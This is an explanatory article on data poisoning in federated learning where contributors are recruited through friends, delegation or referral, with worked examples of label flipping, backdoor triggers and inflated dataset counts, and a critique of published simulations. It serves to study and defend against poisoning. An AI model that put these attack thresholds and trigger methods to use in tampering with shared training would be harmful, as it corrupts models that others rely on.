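# Data poisoning in federated learning when contributors are found through social networks

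## Federated learning and contributors found through friends

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which merges them into a new version. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and fraud detection across several banks.

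Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check them for errors or sabotage. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to make the model go wrong. The problem takes a particular form in systems that use social sourcing, which means finding contributors through social ties, as when a participant passes a task to a friend or recommends an acquaintance. The operator has never dealt with these new contributors and relies on the word of people it has dealt with.

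### One round of training

In a hypothetical project, forty people in one city train a model that estimates air quality from things any phone can record: the place, the hour, the street noise and a photograph of the sky. Each training example pairs those readings with a label (clean, moderate or unhealthy) from an air-quality sensor, which only some phones have. Thirty people signed up directly and ten came through friends. Each of the forty holds about 100 examples.

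Every participating phone is a client. A round, as McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set it out, begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client works through its own examples in small batches. After each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error:

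$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $b$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the error on that batch and $\eta$ for the step size. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends the server an update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. The server combines the clients' updates, and the next round starts from the result.

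At scale, the server has to manage which phones take part in each round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system built at Google, in which tens of thousands of phones may signal within one time window that they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server invites a few hundred, ignores those that report late, and abandons the round if too few report. The air-quality project is small enough to use all forty phones in every round.

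The standard rule for combining the results is federated averaging, a mean weighted by each client's number of examples. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ the total over the set, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is what client $k$ has after local training. Since the weights add up to one, averaging the updates and adding the average to the old model gives the same answer.

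Suppose Ana's phone has 100 examples, Ben's 300 and Chloe's 600, and follow a single parameter that stands at 2.00. Training on Ana's phone raises it by 0.50, on Ben's it rises by 0.20, and on Chloe's it falls by 0.10. The parameter moves by

$$0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times (-0.10) = 0.05$$

and ends at 2.05. A plain mean of the three updates would have moved it by 0.20. Now let Ana claim 1,100 examples while still holding 100. The weights become 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30, and the parameter moves by 0.275, more than five times as far, although nobody's data changed. A server that cannot see the examples cannot count them either. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, list this trick among the known ones: a participant trains on a small dataset and passes it off as a large one to collect a reward.

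Averaging parameters also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. So newcomers need the current model before they can do any useful training, regardless of who recruited them.

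### Why contributors run short

Most phones are unavailable most of the time. In *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn*, Garg, Lee and colleagues (2026) report figures from several production traces, with mean availability between 15% and roughly 50% of the population. In Google's system, nearly 22% of updates arrived too late to count. In a public smartphone trace that *Discount Yourself* (2026) analyses, 30% of the phones never qualified to take part, which usually requires a phone to be charging, on WiFi and with its screen off.

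The phones that do report are not a fair sample. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a server that closes the round after a set number of replies favours phones with fast processors and good connections, so a language model may over-represent their owners. An air-quality model could likewise over-represent leafy districts if expensive phones cluster there.

Some owners could take part but prefer not to. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Learner Referral for Cost-Effective Federated Learning Over Hierarchical IoT Networks*, list limited processing power, battery and the owner's schedule as reasons. Others are willing but lack the equipment. Ottun, Mane and colleagues (2022) start from this problem in *Social-aware Federated Learning*, since a phone without the right sensor has no data to train on. They also describe free-riders, who take the finished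 model and leave the work to others. Requiring a minimum number of updates does not stop free-riding, because a free-rider can send random numbers, which can harm the model.

Recruiting friends seems to solve several of these problems at once. *Social-Aware Clustered Federated Learning with Customized Privacy Preservation* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022) cites an average of about 200 friends per Facebook user, and one of them may own the missing sensor or have an idle phone. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, which rules out checking who the user is. A social tie restores a little of that information, since at least one participant knows the newcomer and has some history with them.

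### Four forms of social sourcing

Ottun and colleagues propose delegation, in which a participant (the initiator) hands a task to a social contact (the delegate). For example, if Mina's phone has no air-quality sensor but Jonas's does, Mina can pass the measuring and training to Jonas.

In the referral scheme by Gao, Ye and colleagues, a registered client either trains the model or recommends a trusted person whom the server does not know. *Multi-Tier Client Selection for Mobile Federated Learning Networks* (Gao, Zhao and Yu, 2023) limits the chain of trust to two steps, so the server may trust a contact of a client it trusts, but nobody beyond that contact.

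In Wang and colleagues' scheme, people who trust one another form a cluster. To protect privacy, the cluster's head combines the members' updates and uploads only the combination to the server. Members of a high-trust cluster can skip the random noise they would otherwise add to their updates, which makes the model more accurate.

Peers can train directly with each other without a central server. Each participant sends its model along its social ties and averages the models it receives, as in the algorithm by He, Tan and colleagues (2019) in *Central Server Free Federated Learning over Single-sided Trust Social Networks*. They say that user A trusts user B if A would like to send information to B. This trust is a judgement about B's discretion, and it gives B no reason to believe that A's model is any good.

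These designs are mostly meant to increase participation, reduce cost or protect privacy. Gao, Zhao and Yu report, on average, 2.06% higher test accuracy and 12.24% lower cost than the best competing selection method. This result comes from a simulation and measures how well referral fills the pool, not how well it keeps bad data out. *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (2025) also covers socially connected clients, but it focuses on how one person's lax privacy choices expose friends and friends of friends.

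### Kinds of bad contribution

Four kinds of conduct can damage a model, and they differ in what the person does and in what the person is after.

| Kind | What the person does | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters the training examples, then trains as instructed | A model that goes wrong |
| Model poisoning | Sends a manipulated update, whatever the local data say | A model that goes wrong |
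| Low-quality data | Trains on wrong, noisy, irrelevant or invented examples | To take part or get paid, with no wish to do damage |
| Free-riding | Skips most or all of the training and sends filler | The model or the payment without the work |

The server has no access to the information in the right-hand column. If an update pushes the model towards calling the air on Harbour Street clean, the server cannot tell whether the sender changed the labels, wrote the numbers by hand, or left the phone indoors next to an air purifier. Intent still matters when designing a remedy, because clearer instructions will help a careless contributor but won't stop an attacker.

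Data poisoning, unlike model poisoning, does not require control over the software. A contributor can do it by holding a sensor over an exhaust pipe. Google's 2019 system used Android's attestation feature, which helps confirm that the phone and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues credited it with some protection against poisoning through compromised devices, but they did not address content farms that steer a model with unmodified phones. Such checks also do not catch the contributor with the sensor, whose phone and app are genuine.

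Google has since changed how training rounds work for its Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs inside protected server hardware whose operator cannot read the data. A client sends no model update that it could falsify, so it cannot carry out model poisoning directly. It can still upload false examples along with true ones.

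Attacks also differ in aim. Raj and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it lowers the model's overall performance or keeps training from converging, and targeted if it harms one task and leaves the rest intact. Shuffling all the labels on a phone is an untargeted attack. A factory owner who wants the model to classify one street as clean might use a targeted attack, such as label flipping (giving examples of one class the label of another) or a backdoor (a planted rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present). Targeted attacks are harder to notice. If the factory's street supplies 2 of every 100 test examples, the model can get all of them wrong and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

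### Honest data that looks wrong

Heterogeneous data, often called non-IID, are data whose distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues define this in terms of the model's average error, which is $F_k(w)$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ on all clients' data. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation. With heterogeneous data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, so an honest client that improves the model on its own data may make it worse for the others.

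*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) classifies differences between contributors' data by label, feature and quantity. In the air-quality project, labels differ because a contributor beside the ring road collects 90 unhealthy examples out of 100, while one beside the park collects 90 clean ones. Features differ because cameras render the same sky differently. Quantity barely varies, at about 100 examples a phone, though it would if one enthusiast recorded ten times as much as anyone else. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that skewed labels, tiny local datasets and differences between users make the updates point in different directions, which can slow training or destabilise it.

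The spread among honest updates makes poisoned ones harder to detect. The ring-road contributor is honest, but their update is far from the average, so a server that discards unusual updates will discard it early. An attacker can also hide a poisoned update in the same spread. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore count heterogeneity among the factors that make poisoning more dangerous.

Recruiting friends may add a further distortion, since friends can hold much the same data. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* (2025) gives a constructed example in which five connected clients hold 1,780 samples, but only 890 are distinct, and three of the clients hold all 890. Federated averaging counts the duplicates at full weight. If the ten friends in the air-quality project all measure the same few streets, data from those streets gets a quarter of the weight in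 the model.

The share that rests on somebody's recommendation is also a quarter. Mina's recommendation of Jonas may be good evidence, since Mina may well know whether Jonas is careful, and a stranger intent on sabotage would have to befriend someone first. But if a thief is using Jonas's account, or malware is running on Jonas's phone, the same tie lets in bad data with Mina's endorsement. Ottun and colleagues expect social links to raise trust in the people supplying data, but warn that the links become a source of attacks once someone steals a digital identity. The question is whether a social tie predicts the quality of a contribution well enough to make up for the route it opens to attackers.

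## How tasks pass from one person to another, and where bad data gets in

In both delegation and referral, the server combines an update from someone another person chose. The two routes differ in who handles the update before it reaches the server, and so in who could notice a problem with it.

### Delegation step by step

Ottun and colleagues assume that the training app can see which of a participant's contacts have also installed it. Every participant must supply a certain number of updates when a coordinator requests them. The coordinator is normally a central authority, but the participants could also elect one. Each valid update earns a payment, and a participant who passes a request on gives some or all of that payment to the person who takes it on.

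In the distributed version, Mina's phone sends its copy of the model to Jonas's phone, which trains it on Jonas's readings and sends back the new parameters. Mina's phone forwards them to the devices that combine the updates. Mina then owes Jonas a share of the payment. Because Mina could keep the money, Ottun and colleagues suggest a reputation system or a contract that the combining devices verify. Either would protect Jonas's pay but would not reveal anything about Jonas's data.

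In the centralised version, a server combines the updates and the coordinator handles the payment. Mina can send Jonas the full model, as before, or only a task description and Mina's identifier. Jonas can send the result straight to the server, with a copy to Mina if Mina needs one.

Bad data or a bad update can enter at every step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mina picks a delegate | A thief controls Jonas's account, or malware on Mina's phone makes the choice | Mina, by speaking to Jonas |
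| Mina passes on the task | Mina sends a tampered model or names the wrong street | Jonas, if the model fails on familiar streets or the address looks odd |
| Jonas takes readings and trains | Jonas changes labels, misplaces the sensor or invents readings | Jonas alone |
| Jonas returns the update | Jonas, or malware on Jonas's phone, sends made-up parameters | Mina and then the server if the update goes through Mina, otherwise only the server |
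| Mina forwards the update (distributed version only) | Mina alters it or substitutes another | The server, and Jonas if Jonas can see what arrived |
| Mina and Jonas collect the payment | They claim money for work that neither did | The coordinator, if it tests updates before paying |

Collecting readings is the hardest step to guard against bad data, because federated learning keeps the readings on each contributor's phone. If a contributor measuring street air quality leaves the phone in a kitchen while somebody fries fish, it will record unhealthy air for a clean street, and nobody else will see the reading.

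Mina might still catch the damage when the update comes back. Ottun and colleagues suggest that the initiator compare how well the model predicts before and after the update. But Mina handed the task on because Mina had no sensor, which also means having no labelled readings to test the model on. The check works better when the initiator has a sensor but a flat battery, though the test readings still come from the initiator's own streets. An update that trains the model to label Harbour Street as clean will pass if Mina has never measured there. The check may also reject an honest update from the ring road because it makes the model slightly worse beside the park where Mina lives. The project could send every phone a few verified readings from all over the city, but an attacker with the app would then receive the test data too.

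In the centralised version this check may not happen, because Jonas's update can go to the server without passing through Mina's phone. Sending Mina a copy helps only if somebody confirms that it matches what the server received. Otherwise Jonas could send a clean update to Mina and a poisoned one to the server.

The distributed version has the opposite weakness. The update reaches the server from Mina's phone, so suspicion falls on Mina, and the server may never have a record of Jonas. An attacker who befriends five participants can send one poisoned update through each of them, and the server's records will show five established clients with one bad round each. Direct upload makes it easier to hold Jonas responsible, but only if the project records the delegate's name as well as the initiator's.

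A task may also travel further than Mina knows. Because each person has few contacts, Ottun and colleagues consider letting a delegate pass the request to one of their own contacts, and so on until it reaches someone who can carry it out. Mina may then trust Jonas without knowing whether she can trust the person who takes the readings. Ottun and colleagues also imagine software agents that trade tasks on their owners' behalf, so that one phone could request an air measurement from another without either owner knowing. They warn that a compromised agent would open a back door. Such agents would also remove the personal judgement about others that friendship was supposed to supply.

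Delegating tasks to reach a rare sensor also sends them to the phones whose data the project can least easily check. When phones have different sensors, Ottun and colleagues suggest giving each type of sensor its own part of the model, with a second part that merges the results. Suppose only four of the forty phones in the air-quality project have a thermal camera. One bad phone then supplies a quarter of the data for the thermal part of the model, instead of a fortieth, and the project has only three other phones to compare it with.

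### What knowing someone can guarantee

Ottun and colleagues hope that social ties will keep poisoned updates out, because saboteurs can hide behind anonymous contributions and it is difficult to run a poisoning detector on every update. They also warn that the ties can let attackers in, through stolen identities or through malware that can poison the data or the model without the phone's owner noticing.

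Mina may know Jonas's character well and still know nothing about the software on his phone, so the hope and the warning are compatible. As an invented example, suppose that one stranger in 50 and one friend in 500 would sabotage the project, and that one phone in 100 carries malware regardless of who owns it. Recruiting friends instead of strangers would cut the share of bad contributors from about 3% to about 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk would come from malware, which Mina can't reduce by knowing Jonas well.

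The size of the gain depends on the first two numbers, which nobody has measured, and on what counts as a friend. Ottun and colleagues include "opportunistic contacts", meaning any device close enough for a direct wireless connection, which could belong to a stranger on the same tram. Their argument for trust covers only people who know each other.

As remedies, Ottun and colleagues propose measuring how much each contribution influences the shared model and ranking contributors by the quality of what they send. Both methods would assess Jonas by his updates, which suggests that Ottun and colleagues do not expect the social tie to be enough by itself.

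### A user study of willingness

Ottun and colleagues tested whether people would delegate tasks. They recruited 30 participants through mailing lists and social media, encouraged them to bring someone they knew, and put them in groups of three. Most came with friends, acquaintances, colleagues or flatmates, though some participants had never met.

The session began with a warm-up auction, in which no one delegated tasks, to give participants a feeling for what sensor data is worth. It was a second-price auction, so the winner's payment depended on a competing bid. Participants privately wrote down how much they would want for tasks such as recording five seconds of noise in a room. The groups made 297 bids over 100 rounds. On average, participants wanted 10 euros for a location reading and 5 euros for a photograph or a sound recording, which Ottun and colleagues attribute to privacy.

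For the delegation, each member of a group received one of three phones, with a high-resolution camera, a thermal camera or an air-quality sensor. The group had five minutes for four tasks, one for each of these sensors and one that needed only the phone's location. Each person could therefore do two tasks alone but needed somebody else for the other two. The researchers paid only participants who completed at least three tasks, so nobody could earn anything by working alone, which makes the willingness to delegate less surprising.

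In half the groups, the "detached" condition, the delegate received a fixed one euro for each task. In the other half, the "attached" condition, the initiator could keep part of that euro. Participants earned an average of 3.00 euros in the detached condition and 2.40 euros in the attached one, but with 15 people in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant.

The findings on payment are inconsistent. Ottun and colleagues report that participants handed out more tasks in the detached condition, which they define as the one where the initiator kept no part of the delegate's euro. Yet they conclude that paying the initiator produces the most requests. Elsewhere they describe participants deciding how to split the payment in the detached condition, so the two labels may have been swapped in parts of the paper. As it stands, a designer cannot use the study to decide whether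 initiators need a share of the money.

The app logged whether people accepted, rejected or completed a task and how long they took, but Ottun and colleagues did not report how accurate the readings were. They left the effect on a model's performance to later work, because measuring it would need several rounds of training. They also did not test poisoning or compare pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. Because the phones belonged to the researchers, the experiment was not exposed to the stolen accounts and infected devices they warned about. The study therefore gives some evidence that people will pass sensing tasks around a small group, but it did not test either the hope or the warning about social ties.

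### Referral to a server that does not know the newcomer

Referral gives the server more control, because it decides whether to use the person a client recommends. In SocFedCS, a scheme by Gao, Zhao and Yu, the server knows some clients from earlier projects, and each of these may have contacts whom the server cannot reach directly. The scheme rates the trust between a known client $m$ and an unknown client $k$ with a number $w_{m,k}$ between 0 and 1, computed from how often their devices communicate. Gao, Zhao and Yu limit trust to two steps to reduce the risk from unreliable recommendations, but they plan to allow longer chains in later work.

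In each round, a known client looks at itself and at every contact for whom $w_{m,k}$ is above zero, and puts forward the candidate with the best score. The server ranks the candidates it receives and takes the best ones. The score combines a term that keeps every known client involved over the long run with the cost of using the candidate. For a referred client, that cost is

$$G = \lambda^{t} T + \lambda^{e} E + \sigma C_0$$

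where $T$ is the time that training and uploading take, $E$ is the energy they use, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between time and energy. The last term is a fixed charge for the referral, and known clients do not incur it.

This formula omits the trust value $w_{m,k}$, which only determines who is eligible for the task. If Mina messages Jonas every day and exchanged one message with a former landlord, both have a trust value above zero, and the landlord gets the task if the landlord's phone is faster. Gao, Zhao and Yu explain the fixed charge by saying that known clients have trusted contacts in their local networks, which assumes that the eligibility check has already excluded untrustworthy contacts.

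In the simulation, requiring unknown clients to be recommended by a known client excludes almost no one. There are 40 known and 80 unknown clients, and each known client is randomly linked to each unknown one with a probability of 0.7. A known client can therefore recommend 56 of the 80 unknown clients on average. The chance that a given unknown client has no link to any known client is $0.3^{40}$, which is practically zero.

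Poisoned data can get in more easily here than in the distributed form of delegation. A client recommends another before any training takes place, and the referred client then uploads its update straight to the server, so the recommender never handles it. Trust depends only on communication, so a bad update does not lower it, and the same contact can return in the next round with the same level of trust. An attacker needs some history of contact with one known client and a phone that takes little time and energy to use. If the server relies on phones to report their own speed and battery, the attacker can fake the second requirement by misreporting them.

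In the related learner-referral scheme by Gao, Ye and colleagues, a registered client recommends a stand-in only when its own phone is too busy to train, and no contact can stand in for two clients at once. If the stand-in needs its phone for other things, the trust value $w$ also sets the fraction of its computing power that it gives to training, so a trust value of 0.8 means 80%. This rule assumes that people lend more to closer friends, which is plausible, but it does not take into account whether closer friends also have better data.

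### What the referral results show

Gao, Zhao and Yu tested SocFedCS on four standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and two sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The server chose 14 clients in each round. They tested one scenario in which every client had a similar mix of images and another in which the mix differed between clients.

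The headline 2.06% gain in accuracy is in percentage points and is relative to FedCS, which takes as many known clients as can finish before a deadline. The headline 12.24% cost saving is relative to a different method, Greedy, which takes the cheapest known clients. Averaged over the four datasets, FedCS costs about 80% more than SocFedCS, and Greedy is nearly 8 points less accurate. FedCS is more accurate than SocFedCS only on the handwritten digits with an even mix, by 97.98% to 97.70%.

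But the rival methods could choose only from the 40 known clients. Each client in the simulation is available 60% of the time, so on average a rival method picks from about 24 phones, while SocFedCS picks from about 72. Any method that chooses the cheapest 14 phones will do better with 72 to choose from, whether or not their owners are friends. Measuring what trust contributed would require giving the rival methods all 120 clients, or filling the second tier with random strangers and running SocFedCS again. Gao, Zhao and Yu report neither comparison, so their result supports only the claim that a larger pool helps.

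The data in the simulation raise a more serious problem. To imitate contributors of different quality, Gao, Zhao and Yu gave each client a share of wrong labels that depends on trust. For a known client $m$ the share is

$$1 - \frac{w_m}{w}$$

where $w_m$ is the sum of client $m$'s trust values with all the unknown clients, and $w$ is the sum over all pairs. An unknown client's share follows the same rule, using the sum of its trust values with all the known clients. The more trust a client has, the fewer wrong labels it gets. The simulation therefore assumes what a designer would most like to know, namely that trusted people have better data.

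Taken literally, the formula also makes nearly all the labels wrong. The 40 known clients' shares of the total trust add up to one, so the average share is 2.5% and the average known client has 97.5% wrong labels. For the 80 unknown clients the average is 98.75%. Even a known client with twice the average trust would have 95% wrong labels. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and if the clients held equal parts of it, only about 830 labels in the whole network would be correct, or roughly eight per class. Gao, Zhao and Yu report an accuracy of 60.17% on that dataset in the first scenario, which is very hard to reconcile with so few correct labels. The experiment probably used less noise than the formula gives, but it is unclear how much less, or how steeply the noise fell as trust rose. Without those details, the accuracy figures are difficult to interpret.

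Gao, Ye and colleagues use the same formula in the learner-referral scheme, with 10 registered and 60 unregistered clients. Taken literally, it gives the registered clients 90% wrong labels on average and the unregistered ones 98.3%. Their comparison is fairer in one respect, since all the methods choose from the same set of actions. The method that always picks the most trusted contact reached the highest accuracy on the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which is unsurprising because label quality was tied to trust, but its cost was much higher.

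The reported "reliability" of each method is the average trust value of the clients it recommends, so choosing the most trusted contacts is the most reliable method by definition. A contributor who talks to everybody would count as highly reliable even if they flipped every label.

The structure of a simulated random network may affect the results. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Graph Discovery in D2D-Enabled Federated Learning*, a 2025 paper on devices that exchange data directly, compares a randomly generated table of trust values with more structured ones, including one with trust in blocks of two to four. The structured tables gave noticeably worse results because devices could obtain less varied data from each other. Real friendships also cluster, so a simulation that assigns them at random may make social recruitment look better than it is.

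### Does trust predict good data?

No study published since 2025 appears to have measured whether socially trusted contributors to federated learning send better data than others. Recent work on social designs addresses related problems. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* deals with duplicate data among friends. In its five-client example, training on only three of the clients cuts redundant samples from 890 to 380 without losing any distinct ones. This saves computing time but doesn't correct errors in the samples that friends share.

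*Accurate Trust Evaluation for Effective Operation of Social IoT Systems* (2025) estimates trust between devices from several kinds of social relationship at once. Its method learns without labelled examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy devices, because such examples are hard to obtain. The same shortage would make it harder to test trust scores against data quality.

The newest work on wrong labels does not use social information. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) covers clients whose annotations differ in quality, and reports steady results with between 25 and 100 clients, and with as few as 20% of them online. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) estimates how far to trust each label by comparing it with a model's prediction. The prediction has to come from a model that did not train on that example. When the model had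 already trained on the label, the method rated labels as more trustworthy than they were, and the final model memorised almost as many wrong labels as it did with no trust estimate.

That method checks Jonas's labels without rating Jonas himself. It also worked less well on real human errors, because averaging clients' updates does not dilute a plausible mistake that many of them make. Friends may be especially prone to sharing such mistakes. If everyone in Mina's circle mistakes sea fog for smog, ten recommendations will bring in ten people who make the same error.

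Evidence on trust itself has to come from outside federated learning. The referral schemes infer trust from how often people communicate, and the first of two links to examine is between contact and closeness. *You Never Call, You Never Write* (2015) compared the call and text-message logs of 36 people with what those people said about their relationships. Frequent or long communication usually did indicate a strong tie. But the researchers made many errors when they used the logs to separate strong ties from weak ones, because people who are close may have little reason to phone each other, such as flatmates who talk all evening.

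The second link is between closeness and the quality of the work. The most encouraging evidence comes from a crowdsourcing project in which people watched videos of web pages loading and judged their speed. In *EYEORG*, Varvello, Blackburn and colleagues (2016) ran two small trials, each with 100 friends and colleagues and 100 paid strangers, and included control questions with known answers. One friend failed a control question in each trial, compared with seven paid strangers in the first and two in the second. The researchers' filter for inattention also removed fewer friends than paid strangers, 10 against 16 in the first trial and 1 against 9 in the second.

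Varvello and colleagues chose these friends carefully rather than at random, and each had promised full commitment to the task. Finding them took ten days, whereas the paid workers signed up within an hour for a total of 12 dollars per trial. This somewhat supports Ottun and colleagues' hopes, because it shows that careful people can find careful friends if they make the effort. But an app that forwards a task to whichever contact has the right sensor does not check how careful that contact is.

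Economists have studied recommendations for paid work more closely. *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment in Kolkata in which participants could refer people from their social networks for casual jobs. Able participants had useful information about their contacts' abilities, but according to a summary in J-PAL's *Leveraging Social Networks for Job Referrals in India*, they recommended able people only when their own pay depended on how the recommended person performed. Less able participants showed little ability to find good people. A recommendation from Mina is therefore more useful if she is good at the task, but a trust value computed from messages doesn't take her skill into account.

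*Why Do Workers Make Job Referrals?* (Witte, 2025) reports the closest recent test, a field experiment in Addis Ababa. It drew on 739 young adults from 16 neighbourhoods, most of them connected to several others in the group. Witte hired people for a day of data entry, paid them for each correct entry, and let them invite a neighbour to the next session. Data entry is closer to labelling than most jobs, and the workers' scores measure accuracy directly.

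An invitation from a neighbour raised a worker's chance of inviting that neighbour back by almost 30 percentage points. People who came in through these return invitations produced 5% to 10% less than other invited workers, and in the last session they also did worse than people whom Witte had picked at random. Workers whom a neighbour had invited for other reasons did better than the random group. A personal recommendation can therefore carry information about quality, which can be lost when people invite each other to return favours. Paying people according to how their recruits performed made them choose better.

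The pattern complicates any score that treats frequent contact as a sign of quality, since people who regularly do each other favours are likely to be in frequent contact too. Witte also found no significant correlation between workers' output and the number of people they were connected to in the neighbourhood. In both referral simulations, by contrast, clients with higher total trust values have better labels, so the best-connected people tend to have the best data.

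None of these workers trained a model, and none had a motive to poison one. A careless typist in Addis Ababa is a fair stand-in for a careless contributor but a poor one for a saboteur, who would try to be liked. The same gap exists outside federated learning. *Social-Network-Assisted Worker Recruitment in Mobile Crowd Sensing* (2018), on recruiting people to collect data with their phones, combined two real friendship networks with behaviour simulated from the answers of 93 online volunteers. The paper acknowledges that the simulated workers may not represent the people in those networks.

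The air-quality project could test for ordinary carelessness directly and inexpensively. It could ask each participant to send a frequent contact, a rare contact and a stranger, all with the same model of phone, to stand beside an official monitoring station for an hour. Comparing their labels with the station's readings would show whether the frequent contacts are more accurate, and by how much.

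## How poisoned examples change the shared model

A wrong label on one phone has a diluted effect on the shared model, because the phone also trains on its other examples and the server then combines the phone's update with everyone else's. How much of the effect remains depends largely on whether honest contributors hold data that contradict the label.

### Label flipping and backdoors

Let $D$ be a client's dataset, a collection of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ is a recording and $y$ is its label. To flip labels, an attacker chooses a source class $s$ and a target class $t$ and replaces $D$ with

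$$D_{s \to t} = \{(x, g(y)) : (x, y) \in D\}, \qquad g(y) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } y = s \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recordings stay the same. If $s$ is "unhealthy" and $t$ is "clean", every unhealthy reading on the phone is now labeled "clean", and the moderate and clean readings keep their labels.

A backdoor usually changes the recordings as well. Let $\tau$ be an operation that adds a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and let $B$ be part of the dataset. The attacker trains on

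$$D_{\tau, t} = D \cup \{(\tau(x), t) : (x, y) \in B\}$$

The attacker wants the resulting model to label an ordinary recording $x$ correctly but output $t$ whenever it is given $\tau(x)$. In the air-quality project, the trigger might be a red sticker in the corner of the photograph. Some triggers occur naturally. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cars with stripes in the background. If a yellow crane stands beside the factory, an attacker can use it as the trigger by relabelling the photographs that show it, without altering the images.

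Neither kind of tampering has to look convincing, because the victim in federated learning cannot see the attackers' training data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Someone who curates a central dataset, by contrast, might notice a photograph of brown haze labelled "clean".

### From one example to an update

Take a reading from Harbour Street to which the current model assigns a probability of 0.7 for unhealthy, 0.2 for moderate and 0.1 for clean. The model gets these probabilities from a score $z_c$ for each class $c$. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, training pushes each score by an amount proportional to

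$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = y_c - p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others.

| Label on the reading | Push on "unhealthy" | Push on "moderate" | Push on "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy (true) | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Clean (flipped) | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |

A flipped label changes the parameters more than the true one would because the model was already mostly right. Local training on the phone adjusts the parameters slightly with each batch, and the update is the sum of these changes. If Jonas has flipped 40 of his 100 labels, his update combines their effects with those of the other 60, and nothing in the list of numbers separates the two.

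The poison weakens as it succeeds. Once the model assigns "clean" a probability of 0.9, a flipped reading pushes that score up by only 0.1, while an honest reading from the same street pushes it down by 0.9. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the readings of one kind carry the flipped label, and the model cannot tell them from the honest ones. The average push on "clean" is then

$$q(1 - p) + (1 - q)(0 - p) = q - p$$

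and training settles where $p = q$. In this idealised case the true label keeps the higher probability as long as fewer than half the readings of that kind are false.

The fraction $q$ is calculated only over readings of the same kind, which matters when contributors recruit their friends. If only four of the forty phones record Harbour Street, and three of them belong to friends of the factory owner, $q$ is three quarters even though 7.5% of the contributors are dishonest. With an artificial trigger such as the sticker, $q$ is close to one from the start, because no honest contributor photographs the sky with a red sticker in the corner.

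### One bad contributor in ten

Now take ten contributors with 100 examples each and follow one parameter through federated averaging. Honest training raises it by 0.20, and training on flipped labels lowers it by 0.40. If bad contributors hold a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the parameter moves by

$$(1 - \alpha) \times 0.20 - \alpha \times 0.40$$

| Contributors | Weight of the bad updates | Movement of the parameter |
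|---|---|---|
| Ten honest | 0% | +0.20 |
| Nine honest, one bad | 10% | +0.14 |
| Seven honest, three bad | 30% | +0.02 |
| Nine honest, one bad who claims 1,100 examples | 55% | −0.13 |

In this example, one bad contributor slows learning by 30%, and three almost stop it. A single bad contributor who lies about the size of their dataset can do more damage than three who report it accurately. The parameter starts to move the wrong way once bad contributors hold more than a third of the total weight, and one person can pass that threshold by claiming just over 450 examples.

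In the full project of forty phones, one bad contributor who reported an accurate count would reduce the movement only from 0.20 to 0.185. If all ten people recruited through friends flipped their labels, the movement would fall to 0.05.

These figures cover a single round. In the next round, the honest phones start from a model that does worse on unhealthy air, so their examples correct it more strongly. An attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep taking part, or take part at the end of training.

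### An early experiment with mislabelled images

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested label flipping in ordinary federated learning, without social recruitment. They divided CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) among 50 participants, giving each a similar mix. In each of 200 rounds, the server chose five participants and averaged their models with equal weight, so nobody could gain influence by claiming more data.

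The damage was measured by recall, the percentage of images in a class that the model labels correctly. Each column below shows the percentage points of recall that the source class lost, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious participants | Dogs labelled as cats | Trousers labelled as dresses | Shirts labelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.21 | 0.42 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 2.27 | 7.34 |
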